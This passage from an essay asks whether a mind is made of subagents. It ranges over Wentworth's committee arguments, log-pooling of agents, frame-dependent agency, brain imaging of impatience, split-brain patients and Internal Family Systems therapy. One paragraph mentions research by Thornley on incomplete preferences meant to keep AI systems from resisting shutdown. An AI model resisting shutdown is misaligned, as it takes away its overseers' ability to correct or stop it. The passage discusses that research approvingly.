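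Her choices may not require a committee, since a single agent who thought all three jobs equally good would also have no reason to move. To rule this out, we can offer her a version of the teaching job with an extra week's holiday. Suppose she would leave the ordinary teaching job for it, but still wouldn't switch between it and nursing or law in either direction. A single utility function can't produce this pattern, because the better teaching job would have to score the same as nursing, and nursing the same as the ordinary teaching job, yet the better job would have to score more than the ordinary one. A committee can produce it, but three different committees of two still fit, because both members must rank the better teaching job just above the ordinary one and disagree about everything else.

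Such gaps could also arise without a committee. The woman may lack the information to compare teaching with law, or may find the comparison too difficult and stay where she is. Wentworth's argument shows that the swaps she accepts can be modeled as a committee's decisions, but it doesn't show that she contains a committee.

### Parts that make a deal

Four years after *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth decided that part of it was wrong. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that the members of such a committee could do better by making a deal that would make them behave like one agent. Wentworth credits the idea to a colleague called Nate.

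In one example, two friends, David and John, have to share a pizza. They start with plain cheese and are offered a different pizza three times, switching only if both prefer the new one. Of the three toppings, David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom, while John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. If they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni. If each gave up that veto, they could sometimes trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, and both would be happier.

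The deal could be unfair if one of these swaps came up more often than the other. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the friends draw lots at the start to decide who gives up a veto, with the odds set so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The scores in the table are Wentworth and Lorell's. The percentages follow if each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings, John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 7/9.

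| Topping | David's score | John's score | Chance of ending with it, no deal | Chance of ending with it, deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The deal moves 4.8 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else. Once the two friends have drawn lots, a single utility function describes everything they accept. If both have given up a veto, it ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If only John has, it ranks pepperoni and anchovy equally. Wentworth and Lorell argue that preferences with gaps of this kind are generally unstable, because there is always a deal that improves on them.

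They call their argument intuitive and not fully rigorous. It assumes that the members have the same beliefs about which offers will come, and the members in the example look ahead when they make the deal but not when they accept or refuse a pizza. Elliot Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being switched off, so he needs those preferences to be stable. In a comment under *Why Not Subagents?*, he objected that an agent who looks ahead doesn't need a deal. It can keep the gaps in its preferences and follow a rule of never choosing a sequence of swaps when another available sequence is better by one member's standards and no worse by anyone's. Wentworth answered that the rule works only if the agent knows in advance which swaps it will be able to make. When somebody offers the friends anchovy, they can't know whether pepperoni will come later.

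People rarely know their future options either, so Wentworth's answer seems stronger for them than it might be for an AI in a controlled setting. But a deal also needs someone to enforce it. If Mara's thrill-seeker promises at seven to leave her alone until nine, nothing obviously stops it from breaking the promise at eight.

If parts can make deals and keep them, a person who seems perfectly unified may contain several parts that have come to terms.

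### When do several agents make up one?

A different approach is to define mathematically what it means for several agents to combine into one. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a set of probabilities for different outcomes. The more an agent favours an outcome, the more probability it gives to it. They combine several agents with a logarithmic pool, or log-pool:

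*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^β₂ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ / *Z*

Here *P*ᵢ(*o*) is the probability that member *i* gives to outcome *o*, and βᵢ is that member's weight. The weights add up to 1, and dividing by *Z* makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1 too. If we take the logarithm of a probability as a measure of how much a member likes an outcome, the formula adds up the members' likings, each multiplied by that member's weight.

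Suppose that Mara's planner would study on 98 per cent of evenings if left to itself, her thrill-seeker would study on 10 per cent, and they have equal weights. Under log-pooling, their combined odds are then the square root of the product of their individual odds. The planner's odds of studying are 49 to 1 and the thrill-seeker's are 1 to 9, so Mara's are 7 to 3, and she studies on 70 per cent of evenings. But equally weighted members who would study on 87.5 and 43.75 per cent of evenings also combine to give 70 per cent. Lee and colleagues proved that any agent can be split in this way into any number of different members from two up, so we learn nothing about Mara from the fact that she can be.

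They therefore add a condition, which is that no member should lose by joining. A member's gain is the average of log *P*ᵢ(*o*) when outcomes occur with the pool's probabilities, minus its average when they occur with the member's own. A member gains if the pool makes its favourite outcomes more likely. The condition is easy to fail:

- If there are only two outcomes, two members who differ can never both avoid losing. The pool's probabilities lie between theirs, so at least one of them gets less of the outcome it favours.
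- If there are three or more outcomes, every member can gain.
- If the pool is instead a weighted average of the members' probabilities, there is no case in which some members gain and none loses. Averaging in this way amounts to drawing lots each time to decide which member is in charge.

So a planner and a thrill-seeker who only ever choose between the textbook and the phone can't both benefit from being parts of Mara. Nor can they both benefit if they take turns, as in the flatmate's original account. But suppose Mara can also revise with friends. The planner gives 90 per cent probability to revising with friends, 9 per cent to studying alone and 1 per cent to the phone. The thrill-seeker also gives 90 per cent to revising with friends, but 9 per cent to the phone and 1 per cent to studying alone. With equal weights, the pool gives 93.75 per cent to revising with friends and 3.125 per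 cent to each of the others. Each member's average score rises from about −0.358 to −0.318, because pooling raises the probability of the option they both prefer.

Some of Lee and colleagues' other results limit how far an interpreter could take this. Some groups of agents can't all gain from joining together, whatever their weights. If a part that gains by joining a larger whole is itself divided in two, one of the halves may lose, so a split that passes at one level of detail can fail at the next. But if a whole can be split so that every member gains, so can any whole that is similar enough. Lee and colleagues also apply the theory to the personas of language models. If training strengthens a friendly persona while the model's overall behaviour stays almost the same, and no other persona on the friendly side loses weight, a persona that opposes it must also become stronger.

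An agent in this theory is a set of probabilities at one moment. It is much simpler than the thrill-seeker that goes looking for a laptop, and it needn't have any way of pursuing its favourite outcome when blocked. We might use the theory to work out whether several such tendencies fit together, but we would still need the substitution test to find out whether any of them is an agent in the ordinary sense.

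### A check where everything is visible

Researchers can examine every part of a language model, which nobody can yet do with Mara's brain. In *When Do Transformer Components Compose?* (2026), Ren, Lee and Kondor applied the log-pool condition to three fairly small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They divided each model's components into groups and called a division feasible if no group lost by belonging to the whole. They tried random divisions and also searched for feasible ones with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best divisions found so far.

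Random divisions often met the condition in Llama, rarely in Pythia and never in Gemma. The search found a feasible division in all but one of the cases tried on trained models. When the models' parameters were scrambled, keeping their overall spread the same, feasible divisions almost disappeared, whether the divisions were random or found by search. The condition therefore reflects something the models acquired in training and isn't just an artefact of the formula.

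That is good evidence of structure, but not of subagents. If many random divisions of Llama pass, passing can't show that a particular division is correct. Ren and colleagues leave open whether they are measuring subagents, the coherence of the model's probabilities, or a broader kind of coherence among its components. The researchers could see everything inside the model and had an exact criterion, but the number of subagents remained unknown. This gives a strong realist less reason to hope that looking inside a person would settle how many parts she has.

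### Perhaps minds aren't made of agents

Some critics think the whole approach is a mistake. They accept that a mind has components with different abilities and tendencies, but deny that these components are much like agents. They also say the idea has always appealed more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists. In their view, you can describe a mind as a committee, as you can describe it in many other ways, but the description isn't very useful.

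The critics' case is strongest when a simpler account explains the same conflict. Nobody can hold a whole future in mind at once, so a person reacts to whichever aspect of it she is thinking about. Mara wants to spend the evening studying when she thinks about passing her exam, but not when she thinks about the next three hours. One agent with a limited mind would then seem divided, and an interpreter could name a subagent after each thought. To answer the critics, the flatmate would have to show that assuming a thrill-seeker helps predict something that shifting attention doesn't. For example, the thrill-seeker might keep the same goal through several obstacles while Mara was thinking about something else.

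### Does being an agent depend on how you look?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) deny that there is a fact about whether something is an agent. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that nobody can decide whether something meets any of these four conditions without first making a choice that the thing itself doesn't settle. They call a set of such choices a reference frame.

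An agent's boundary can be drawn in more than one place. In Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the world. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include when we describe causes and effects. A goal is easy to find in anything. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. Whether a fixed rule that produces different actions in different situations is adaptive depends on whether we count any change of action or only a change in the rule.

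The last example affects the substitution test. When Mara turns from the phone to the laptop, the flatmate sees a new way of reaching an old goal, but her brother might see an old habit of looking at the nearest screen. They disagree about what counts as new, and watching her more closely may not settle the disagreement.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively by watching a system's behaviour or by searching its internal states for goals, because both methods show only how well a formal model fits the system. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) notes that when observers identify agents from outside by taking the intentional stance, their answer may depend on how much agency they assume.

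Kagan and colleagues object that this would make agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They look instead at how a system processes information and distinguish three classes. The simplest systems react to their input without memory. Others have a memory but always transform their input in the same way. In the third class, the system's own past activity changes how it transforms its input. They propose that only systems in the third class can be agents, though not all of them are. This condition may exclude a simple thermostat, but it probably won't help us count Mara's parts, because whatever forms her habits also changes with her past activity and would meet the condition as easily as a thrill-seeker would.

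In any case, their objection doesn't refute Abel and colleagues, because something can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, and anyone can check both facts. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) argues the same about its own definition of an agent. The definition depends on what the researcher counts as outside the system and how far ahead she looks, but the paper's comparisons hold those choices fixed, so the result isn't an arbitrary effect of the observer. The comparison with trains is limited, though, because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues say they have not yet given even a precise definition of a frame. They suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, which would bring us back to the pattern view.

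Their argument also applies to whole people. Mara too would be an agent only relative to a frame, so this is no special objection to the thrill-seeker. The two differ in how much the frames agree. Under almost any frame that someone would actually use, Mara's boundary is in roughly the same place, at her skin or at the end of her stick. But the thrill-seeker and the planner share her eyes, her hands and her memory of where the laptop is, and nothing in the thrill-seeker's behaviour shows where one stops and the other begins.

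## Can evidence from the brain settle the question?

Mara's flatmate can't tell from watching her where the thrill-seeker stops and the planner begins, but a strong realist expects to find the boundary in Mara's brain. If two systems compete to control how she spends her evenings, different parts of her brain should become active as each gains control, and damage to one system should leave the other working. Researchers have looked for such divisions in how people choose between sooner and later rewards, in how they combine habit with planning, and in patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain.

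### Money today or more money later

Many people would take $10 today over $11 tomorrow, but would rather have $11 in a year and a day than $10 in a year. Economists can describe this with two numbers, β and δ. A reward of *u* is worth *u* if it arrives immediately and β × δ^*t* × *u* if it arrives after a delay of *t*. The number δ reduces the reward's value steadily with each week of waiting, while β reduces the value of any delayed reward by a further fixed proportion.

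Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is 0.99 a week. Then $25 in two weeks is worth 0.7 × 0.99² × 25 = $17.15, so the person takes $20 today. If both payments come two weeks later, the $20 is worth $13.72 and the $25 is worth $16.81, so she waits for the larger sum.

In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues proposed that β and δ come from two brain systems. They scanned 14 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Each person chose repeatedly between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one. The payments ranged from $5 to $40, with delays of up to six weeks, and each person received the payment from one of their choices, picked at random.

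When people could get money that day, activity was higher in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and some connected areas that respond to rewards. Lateral areas of the prefrontal cortex and areas of the parietal cortex were active during every choice, whatever the delay. When people turned down money that day to get more later, these prefrontal and parietal areas were more active than the reward areas. When they took the money that day, the two systems were about equally active. McClure's team compared the two systems to the grasshopper and the ant in Aesop's fable.

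The reward areas match the flatmate's thrill-seeker fairly well, but the lateral areas match a planner less well. The team identified the lateral areas by finding those that were active during all choices and keeping the ones that were more active when the choice was hard. An area that helps with any difficult decision would meet both criteria, even if it didn't favour patience.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher also challenged the idea of the grasshopper, a separate impatient system in the brain. In 2007, they scanned ten people who chose between $20 immediately and larger sums after delays of up to six months. They worked out from each person's choices how much a given delay reduced the value of money to that person. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with this subjective value, even when the money was weeks or months away.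 McClure's team had assigned all three areas to the impatient system, which was supposed to respond mainly to immediate rewards.

Both results could be true if money today produces more activity simply because people value it more. McClure's team tried to rule this out by correcting for value, but they assumed that value falls by a steady 7.5 per cent a week. If discounting is hyperbolic, and value falls steeply at first, their correction would have missed some of the extra value of immediate money.

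Kable and Glimcher (2010), in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, later proposed that people discount each reward relative to the soonest one on offer. Someone choosing between $20 in 60 days and $40 in 90 days would treat the $20 as if it were immediate and the $40 as if it were 30 days away. On this account, a few valuation areas in the brain serve as a final common pathway for all such choices, and no second system competes with them.

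Other evidence also suggests that immediate rewards are special. McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007), in *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards*, found the original pattern again when thirsty people chose between small drinks a few minutes apart. When the soonest drink was ten minutes away, the reward areas no longer responded differently to it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the soonest reward counts as immediate. Luo, Ainslie and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral and Neural Evidence of Incentive Bias for Immediate Rewards*, compared immediate rewards with delayed ones that the same people had valued equally, and still found a bias towards the immediate ones. In *Delay discounting without decision-making* (2015), reward areas did not respond differently to money in 10 days and money in 100. But the participants had no decision to make, so they may have ignored the difference.

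*Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* (2024) pooled the results of many experiments. Largely the same areas were active when people chose the smaller, sooner reward and when they assigned a high subjective value to something. No area was consistently more active when people chose to wait. This weakens the case for a patient subagent in particular, although an area could matter for patience without showing up in this kind of comparison.

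A single valuation system that gives extra weight to immediate rewards fits the evidence at least as well as two systems do. This doesn't prove that there is only one, because each point in an fMRI image averages the activity of many neurons, so two intermingled populations could look like a single signal. *Encoding of Marginal Utility across Time in the Human Brain* (2009) presents an intermediate view, in which the brain represents different components of value and the dorsal striatum may combine them into one overall value.

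Dividing the brain by what its areas do may give more than two systems. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* (2024) describes a model by Frost and McNaughton with five, which represent the options, retrieve relevant memories, work out values, compare the options and produce a movement. These systems are separable, but they are not subagents. The memory and movement systems, for example, do not have competing goals, such as getting Mara to study and getting her to pick up the phone. Both would be at work on every one of her 200 evenings.

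### Habit and planning in a simple game

Another research programme looked for a division between habit and planning. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, scanned 17 people while they played 201 rounds of a game now known as the two-step task. In each round, a player first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its usual coloured screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30 per cent. On that screen, the player chose between two more symbols and either won money or did not. The chances of winning kept changing slowly, so players had to keep learning.

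Suppose the left symbol leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the right symbol does the reverse. A player chooses left, lands on blue, and wins. A "model-free" learner repeats whatever led to a reward, so it becomes more likely to choose left again. A "model-based" learner also considers how likely each symbol is to lead to each screen. If the win raises its estimate of the blue screen's value by 0.2, the value of choosing right rises by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the value of choosing left by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so it becomes more likely to switch to the right.

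| Previous round | Model-free learner's opening choice | Model-based learner's opening choice |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | More likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |
| Usual screen, no win | More likely to switch | More likely to switch |
| Unusual screen, win | More likely to repeat | More likely to switch |
| Unusual screen, no win | More likely to switch | More likely to repeat |

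The players' choices showed signs of both kinds of learning. When Daw and colleagues fitted a formula that mixed the two, the median weight was 61 per cent on the model-free values and 39 per cent on the model-based ones. Signs of model-free learning were clear in 14 of the 17 players and signs of planning in 10, with both clear in 7.

Most researchers expected the ventral striatum to belong to the model-free system. Activity there reflects prediction errors, the differences between the rewards a person gets and the rewards she expected. If the striatum were part of a separate habit system, these errors should not have depended on the map of the game, even in players who used the map to choose. Instead, the signal reflected a mix of expectations based on the map and expectations formed without it, and it reflected more planning in players who planned more. Daw and colleagues took this as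 a challenge to the idea of a separate model-free learner and suggested that the results of planning might help train habits.

They did not conclude that the two systems are one. Experiments on animals suggest that each can still work when researchers damage areas associated with the other, and the fMRI signal in the striatum may combine activity from several sources. But even a clean separation would not have shown that the flatmate has two subagents. In this game, both kinds of learning serve the same goal of winning money, and differ only in how they find the choices that lead to it. Someone who does sums both in her head and on a calculator uses two separate mechanisms, but nobody would say that the mechanisms have different goals.

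The evidence for a mixture has also become less secure. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare recount how they set out to study habits with a similar game. They found effects of reward that neither kind of learning could explain and concluded that their players had misunderstood the game, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that explained the unusual screens. In a poster with the same title, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) reported using two stories, about magic carpets and spaceships, with 45 players in all.

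The stories removed nearly all sign of model-free learning. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) also showed in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that players who only plan can seem to mix planning with habit if they misunderstand how the task works. A player might believe, for example, that one of the opening symbols brings bad luck on whatever screen follows. Because she plans around this false belief, she will tend to drop that symbol after a loss even if the loss came on an unusual screen, just as a player acting out of habit would.

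Misunderstanding may not be the only reason people appear to choose by habit. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) found in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* that people's mouse movements could reveal knowledge of a task's structure that they did not use in their choices. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) raises the possibility that apparent habits come from learning whole sequences of actions. Conversely, a simple learner that exploits regularities in where rewards appear can look as if it plans.

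The figure of 61 per cent, like the share of control that Masatlioglu and Vu could recover from choice frequencies, measures the balance between two systems only if the formula contains the right two systems. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-stage experiment in which the demands of the environment guided how far people relied on planning. We would expect this from a single agent that plans when planning is worth the effort, but two systems with a suitable arbitration rule could do the same.

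### Two hemispheres, one patient

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak.

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested patients after this operation by flashing pictures on one side of a screen, too briefly for the patients to move their eyes. When a picture appeared on the left, a patient typically said he had seen nothing, but his left hand picked out the matching object. Sperry concluded that each hemisphere had a conscious mind of its own.

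The best evidence of separate goals came from a teenager known as P.S., whom Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested in the 1970s. His right hemisphere could not speak but, unusually, it could spell. When they asked him aloud what job he wanted, he said he would be a draughtsman. When they arranged the question so that only his right hemisphere received all of it, his left hand used letter tiles to spell "automobile race". This looks like a different ambition on each side of a physical boundary, but it is one answer from one unusual patient, and many teenagers with intact brains would also answer that question differently on different days.

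P.S. also showed how freely people can explain their own behaviour. In another test, his left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. From a set of pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When the researchers asked him why, he said he needed the shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it had apparently made up a reason for what the other hemisphere had done.

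A few patients have a hand that seems to act against them. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* (2023) gives the example of someone who knows what she wants to wear while one hand reaches for something else. These patients regard the hand as misbehaving and do not report another personality taking control. Their reports seem to be only weak evidence against a second self, because they come from the hemisphere that can talk, which would probably describe the situation the same way even if a silent self controlled the other hand.

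In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues questioned the standard account after testing two split-brain patients. As expected, neither patient could compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But wherever something appeared in view, both could report its presence and rough location, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. Pinto's team concluded that the operation divides perception but not consciousness. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues similarly concluded that automatic processes are split in these patients while conscious ones remain unified.

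Gazzaniga and other critics replied that two separate minds could produce the same answers by sharing information in other ways. Each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, and some connections between the hemispheres lie below the corpus callosum. One hemisphere can also cue the other through the body they share, for example with a small head movement that the other can detect. The patient's behavior could therefore come from one mind that sees two separate fields or from two minds that have learned to cooperate.

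de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, brought together researchers with different views of the dispute, including Pinto. They agreed that the operation disrupts a great deal of perception and attention while leaving the control of action largely unified, but they judged the evidence insufficient to show whether a patient has one consciousness or two. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) sets out the puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true: each person has one mind that comes from one integrated brain, cutting the connection produces two separate conscious experiences, and patients' experience is largely unified. Sperry rejected the claim about unified experience, and others reject the claim about two experiences. The theory itself rejects the claim that each person has one integrated mind, and holds that everyone's unity is only apparent.

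Specialists disagree about whether split-brain patients have one mind or two, even though this should be the easiest case for a strong realist, since a surgeon has made the boundary and a scan can confirm it. Finding two minds after the operation also wouldn't show that there were two before. If a company divides into two firms, each may soon have its own plans, but it doesn't follow that the company already contained two firms. Mara's corpus callosum is intact, and nobody has suggested that her planner is in one hemisphere and her thrill-seeker in the other.

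### A wiring diagram without labels

Perhaps these experiments are inconclusive only because scanners are crude and patients are few. Armstrong's essay *Learning human preferences* considers what an interpreter would know with much better access. He distinguishes three levels:

- Black-box access reveals only what an agent does in response to each input. Complete access of this kind amounts to knowing its policy.
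- White-box access also reveals the algorithm inside, including its modules and the connections between them.
- Structured white-box access adds labels that state what the modules are, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

Many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so an interpreter can't infer the mechanism from behaviour alone. Armstrong thinks that preferring simple explanations works well for this step, but it works badly for the next one, which is labelling the parts of the mechanism. Suppose a diagram shows two modules that both receive observations and send signals to a third, which chooses an action. We could label either of the first two "beliefs" and the other "preferences" without changing the diagram. If labels only have to attach to boxes, any other words would fit equally well.

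An interpreter can also redraw the boxes so that beliefs and preferences are just two wires that pass information along, and the action selector contains everything else. This diagram is simpler than a sensible one because it has fewer boundaries to specify, and it amounts to the indifferent planner from Armstrong's work with Mindermann. A complete map of Mara's neurons would therefore not identify the planner, or even show that the planner is a separate box.

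In a comment under the essay, a reader went further and suggested that no part of the algorithm may correspond to preferences. Observers might instead calculate preferences from many of the algorithm's features, as a doctor calculates body mass index from height and weight. Preferences could still be real in that case, but nobody could find them by looking for a module.

One reason for optimism, raised in another comment, is that separating goals from the rest of the mechanism can simplify a description. When ice hockey teams change ends for the second period, all the players start skating the other way. Someone who has described each team as wanting to score in its opponents' net can explain this at once, while someone who has described only the players' movements has to start again. The reply was that the division may seem simple only to those who already think about minds as humans do.

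### Where labels might come from

The most natural way to label a module is by what it does for the rest of the system. Suppose one module in Mara's brain holds the number 0.8, another holds 10, and a third multiplies them to get the appeal of her phone. Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so we can't tell from the third module which number is a belief. But if Mara learns that all her friends are away and have stopped posting, the 0.8 might fall to 0.2 while the 10 stays the same. The number that changed looks like a belief about how likely she is to find something amusing, and the other looks like how much she cares about amusement.

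Armstrong proposes a rule of this sort, that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. The rule is helpful but not reliable, since Mara's desire for lunch disappears within half an hour, while she has believed since she was small that fire burns. Armstrong suggests adding many more such rules, such as that red faces and shouting indicate anger, until only something that is clearly a preference could fit them all. Like the normative assumptions in his work with Mindermann, these rules have to come from people.

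A strong realist can fairly reply that scientists in every field have to define their terms. Chemists had to decide what counted as an acid before they could discover which substances were acids, and that did not make acidity subjective. If the usual marks of a preference all pointed to the same module, the interpreter would have little to choose. More is left to the interpreter when the marks point to different modules, or when one area has several marks at once. In the two-step task, the ventral striatum carried expectations from both habit and planning, so neither "habit" nor "planning" would be quite the right label for it.

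Evolutionary history might settle such cases. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan hold that a heart is for pumping blood, not for making a thumping noise, because pumping helped the animals that had earlier hearts survive and reproduce. On this view, the heart's function doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Similarly, one of Mara's brain systems might be for pursuing rewards even if it now mostly pursues notifications.

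But natural selection never favoured a system for passing exams, and Mara's planner, if she has one, gets most of its aims from her upbringing and learning. Evolutionary history can also be too coarse to show exactly what a system is for. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves past it, and nearly all such things in its ancestors' ponds were insects. Selection would have favoured the same mechanism whether we say it is for catching insects or small dark moving things. What a system evolved to do can also differ from what the person wants. For example, having an ancient system that stores fat against famine does not show that Mara wants to gain weight.

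The remaining possibility is to intervene in the brain and see what changes. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* (2020) reports that magnetic stimulation of an area near the back of the brain affected how people chose between sooner and later rewards. This is better evidence than a scan because it shows that the area influences these choices. The researchers proposed that the area helps people focus on their own future outcomes, but they did not conclude that they had found a patient self.

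Suppose a similar intervention made Mara use her phone more. The area might contain her concern about the exam, her belief that revision works, her ability to imagine the exam hall or her ability to stop her hand from reaching for the phone. Each label leads to different predictions. If the area helps her imagine the future, stimulating it should also make her worse at picturing next summer's holiday, but if it holds only her concern about the exam, her plans for the holiday should not change. Enough interventions could rule out most labels that anyone would seriously propose. The exceptions are labels that lead to the same predictions as another label for every possible intervention, such as one that reverses both the meaning of a signal and the way the rest of the brain uses it.

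### Separate machinery and separate agents

Brain injury can destroy a person's ability to see movement while she still sees colour and shape, so these abilities depend on partly separate machinery. Nobody infers from this that she has one self that sees motion and another that sees colour. Two systems can be entirely separate and still serve the same goal, or have no goals at all, so separate machinery is not enough to make separate agents.

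Separate subagents don't require a physical division in the brain either. When Dennett's computer in the Game of Life plays chess against itself, White and Black want opposite results, and an observer can predict each one's moves by asking what it wants. But the same routine could choose the moves for both, using only a record of whose turn it is to determine which king to protect. An engineer searching the grid would then find no White region or Black region. Mara might likewise have a single valuation system that settles into one pattern when she has a textbook in front of her and another when she sees her phone. Clinicians also describe people with dissociative identities who have several selves in a brain that has not been surgically divided.

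A strong realist could answer that White and Black are at least separate processes, even if they take place in the same cells. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up most of the appeal of brain evidence. To identify the two processes, the engineer has to know that the system is playing chess and has two sides, so she would already be relying on the pattern that strong realists hoped to check by finding the processes.

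Brain evidence can still refute particular claims about how a split works. If the flatmate says that the thrill-seeker runs on a system that ignores everything in the future, Kable and Glimcher's results count against that claim. Brain evidence could also make her disagreement with the doctor, who thinks that short nights change what Mara wants, partly testable. Suppose researchers scanned Mara after a short night and found that her valuation areas responded to the phone as usual, while the areas that normally help her stop a movement were much less active. The doctor would have to explain why a self that wants relief puts no extra value on the phone. The flatmate could say that the planner was too tired to resist, but Mara's brother could use the same evidence to say that Mara herself was too tired.

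## Do the parts people report exist before anyone looks for them?

Nobody can find Mara's thrill-seeker from a brain scan alone, but a therapist could ask her about it. In Internal Family Systems (IFS), clients describe parts that have their own fears and wishes, and sometimes ages and names. A strong realist could take these descriptions as introspective reports of something that was already there. But people make things up to answer a question, often without noticing, as the split-brain patient did when he explained the shovel. A person might even make up a part and later come to have it, because she starts to live by the description.

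### What happens in an IFS session

An IFS session can start from any passing thought, feeling or bodily sensation, which therapists call a trailhead. Suppose Mara mentions that her chest feels restless when she opens her textbook. The therapist asks her to focus on the restlessness, then asks how she feels towards it. If she hates it, the therapist assumes that the hatred comes from another part and asks that part to stand aside. If she is curious about it or feels sorry for it, the therapist takes this as a sign that her Self is present.

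Mara can then ask the restless part what it does for her and what it fears would happen if it stopped. She might answer that it gets her away from the textbook before she can feel stupid. That would make it a manager, because it keeps a painful feeling from arising. If it acted only after she felt stupid, it would be a firefighter. The feeling itself might belong to an exile, such as a nine-year-old Mara whose teacher laughed at her. *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems* (Ally, Veltz and colleagues, 2026) divides the treatment into two phases. In unblending, the client learns to notice a part without being taken over by it. In unburdening, she revisits painful memories in her imagination with the exile that carries them, and comes to see them differently.

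Ally and colleagues describe parts as self-organising patterns shaped by a person's history, family and culture. This is more cautious than the claim in the IFS outline that experience affects parts but does not create them. But they also claim that moving from one part to the next reveals "an internal architecture" that mindfulness exercises do not map. The word "architecture" seems to imply that at least the connections between parts exist before therapists discover them.

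An IFS session is a poor test of that claim. The therapist repeats the questions until the client feels compassion for her parts, which she often comes to see as protectors. If Mara kept hating her restlessness, the therapist would conclude that a hostile part was still in the way, not that she had no parts. People who had parts would probably report them after such a session, but people who had none might too.

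People who try the method also have very different experiences. Some describe an inner space where their parts answer questions, and say they do not control the answers. Others say they would have to decide everything about a part and then pretend they had not. The first group's experience seems to suggest that the parts already existed, but novelists also say their characters surprise them. If an answer surprises Mara, she did not consciously choose it, but she may still have produced it only because someone asked.

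### What might be there before the questions

Sotala has proposed a mechanism that could exist before any therapist asks about it. In Clearer Thinking's *How many minds do you have?* (2022), a podcast interview, he compares people to a robot that runs one program to clean and switches to another when it needs to recharge. He thinks people have many more programs, and that several run at once. His example is someone who resolves not to have the usual argument with a partner but is drawn into it anyway, because the situation activates a different set of priorities.

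He combines this with global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. On this theory, many brain systems compete to put information into a shared workspace, and whatever gets in becomes available to most of the others. People can report what is in the workspace, but not most of what happens outside it.

If Sotala is right, the therapist's questions do not create everything that clients find. But the robot's recharging program has no opinion about cleaning or fear of what would happen if it stopped. If a therapist asked it about its fears, some other process would have to produce the answer. Sotala also accepts that it is sometimes more useful to think of a person as one agent whose goals change with the situation. His account therefore gives a reason to think that people have the raw material for parts, but not that this material is already divided into the characters they describe.

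Some people who once thought of themselves as several subagents have given up the idea for this reason. On one such view, a mind is a single system of preferences that sometimes work together and sometimes conflict. A subagent is then like an actor's mask. The actor may seem to become someone else, and may even forget himself, but the mask only lets some of his own preferences show while hiding the rest. Talking to a part can then help a person notice wishes she usually ignores, although the part did not exist as a separate agent before she gave it a voice.

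### Would success in therapy show that the parts were there?

The early results for IFS were striking, but the studies were small and had no comparison group. Hodgdon, Anderson and colleagues gave 16 sessions to people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Of the 13 who completed the treatment, only one still had the diagnosis at the end and a month later. Ally and colleagues followed 30 patients in a 16-week online group programme, and 24 completed the study. Their symptoms fell and they became more compassionate towards themselves, but some of them might have improved without the programme.

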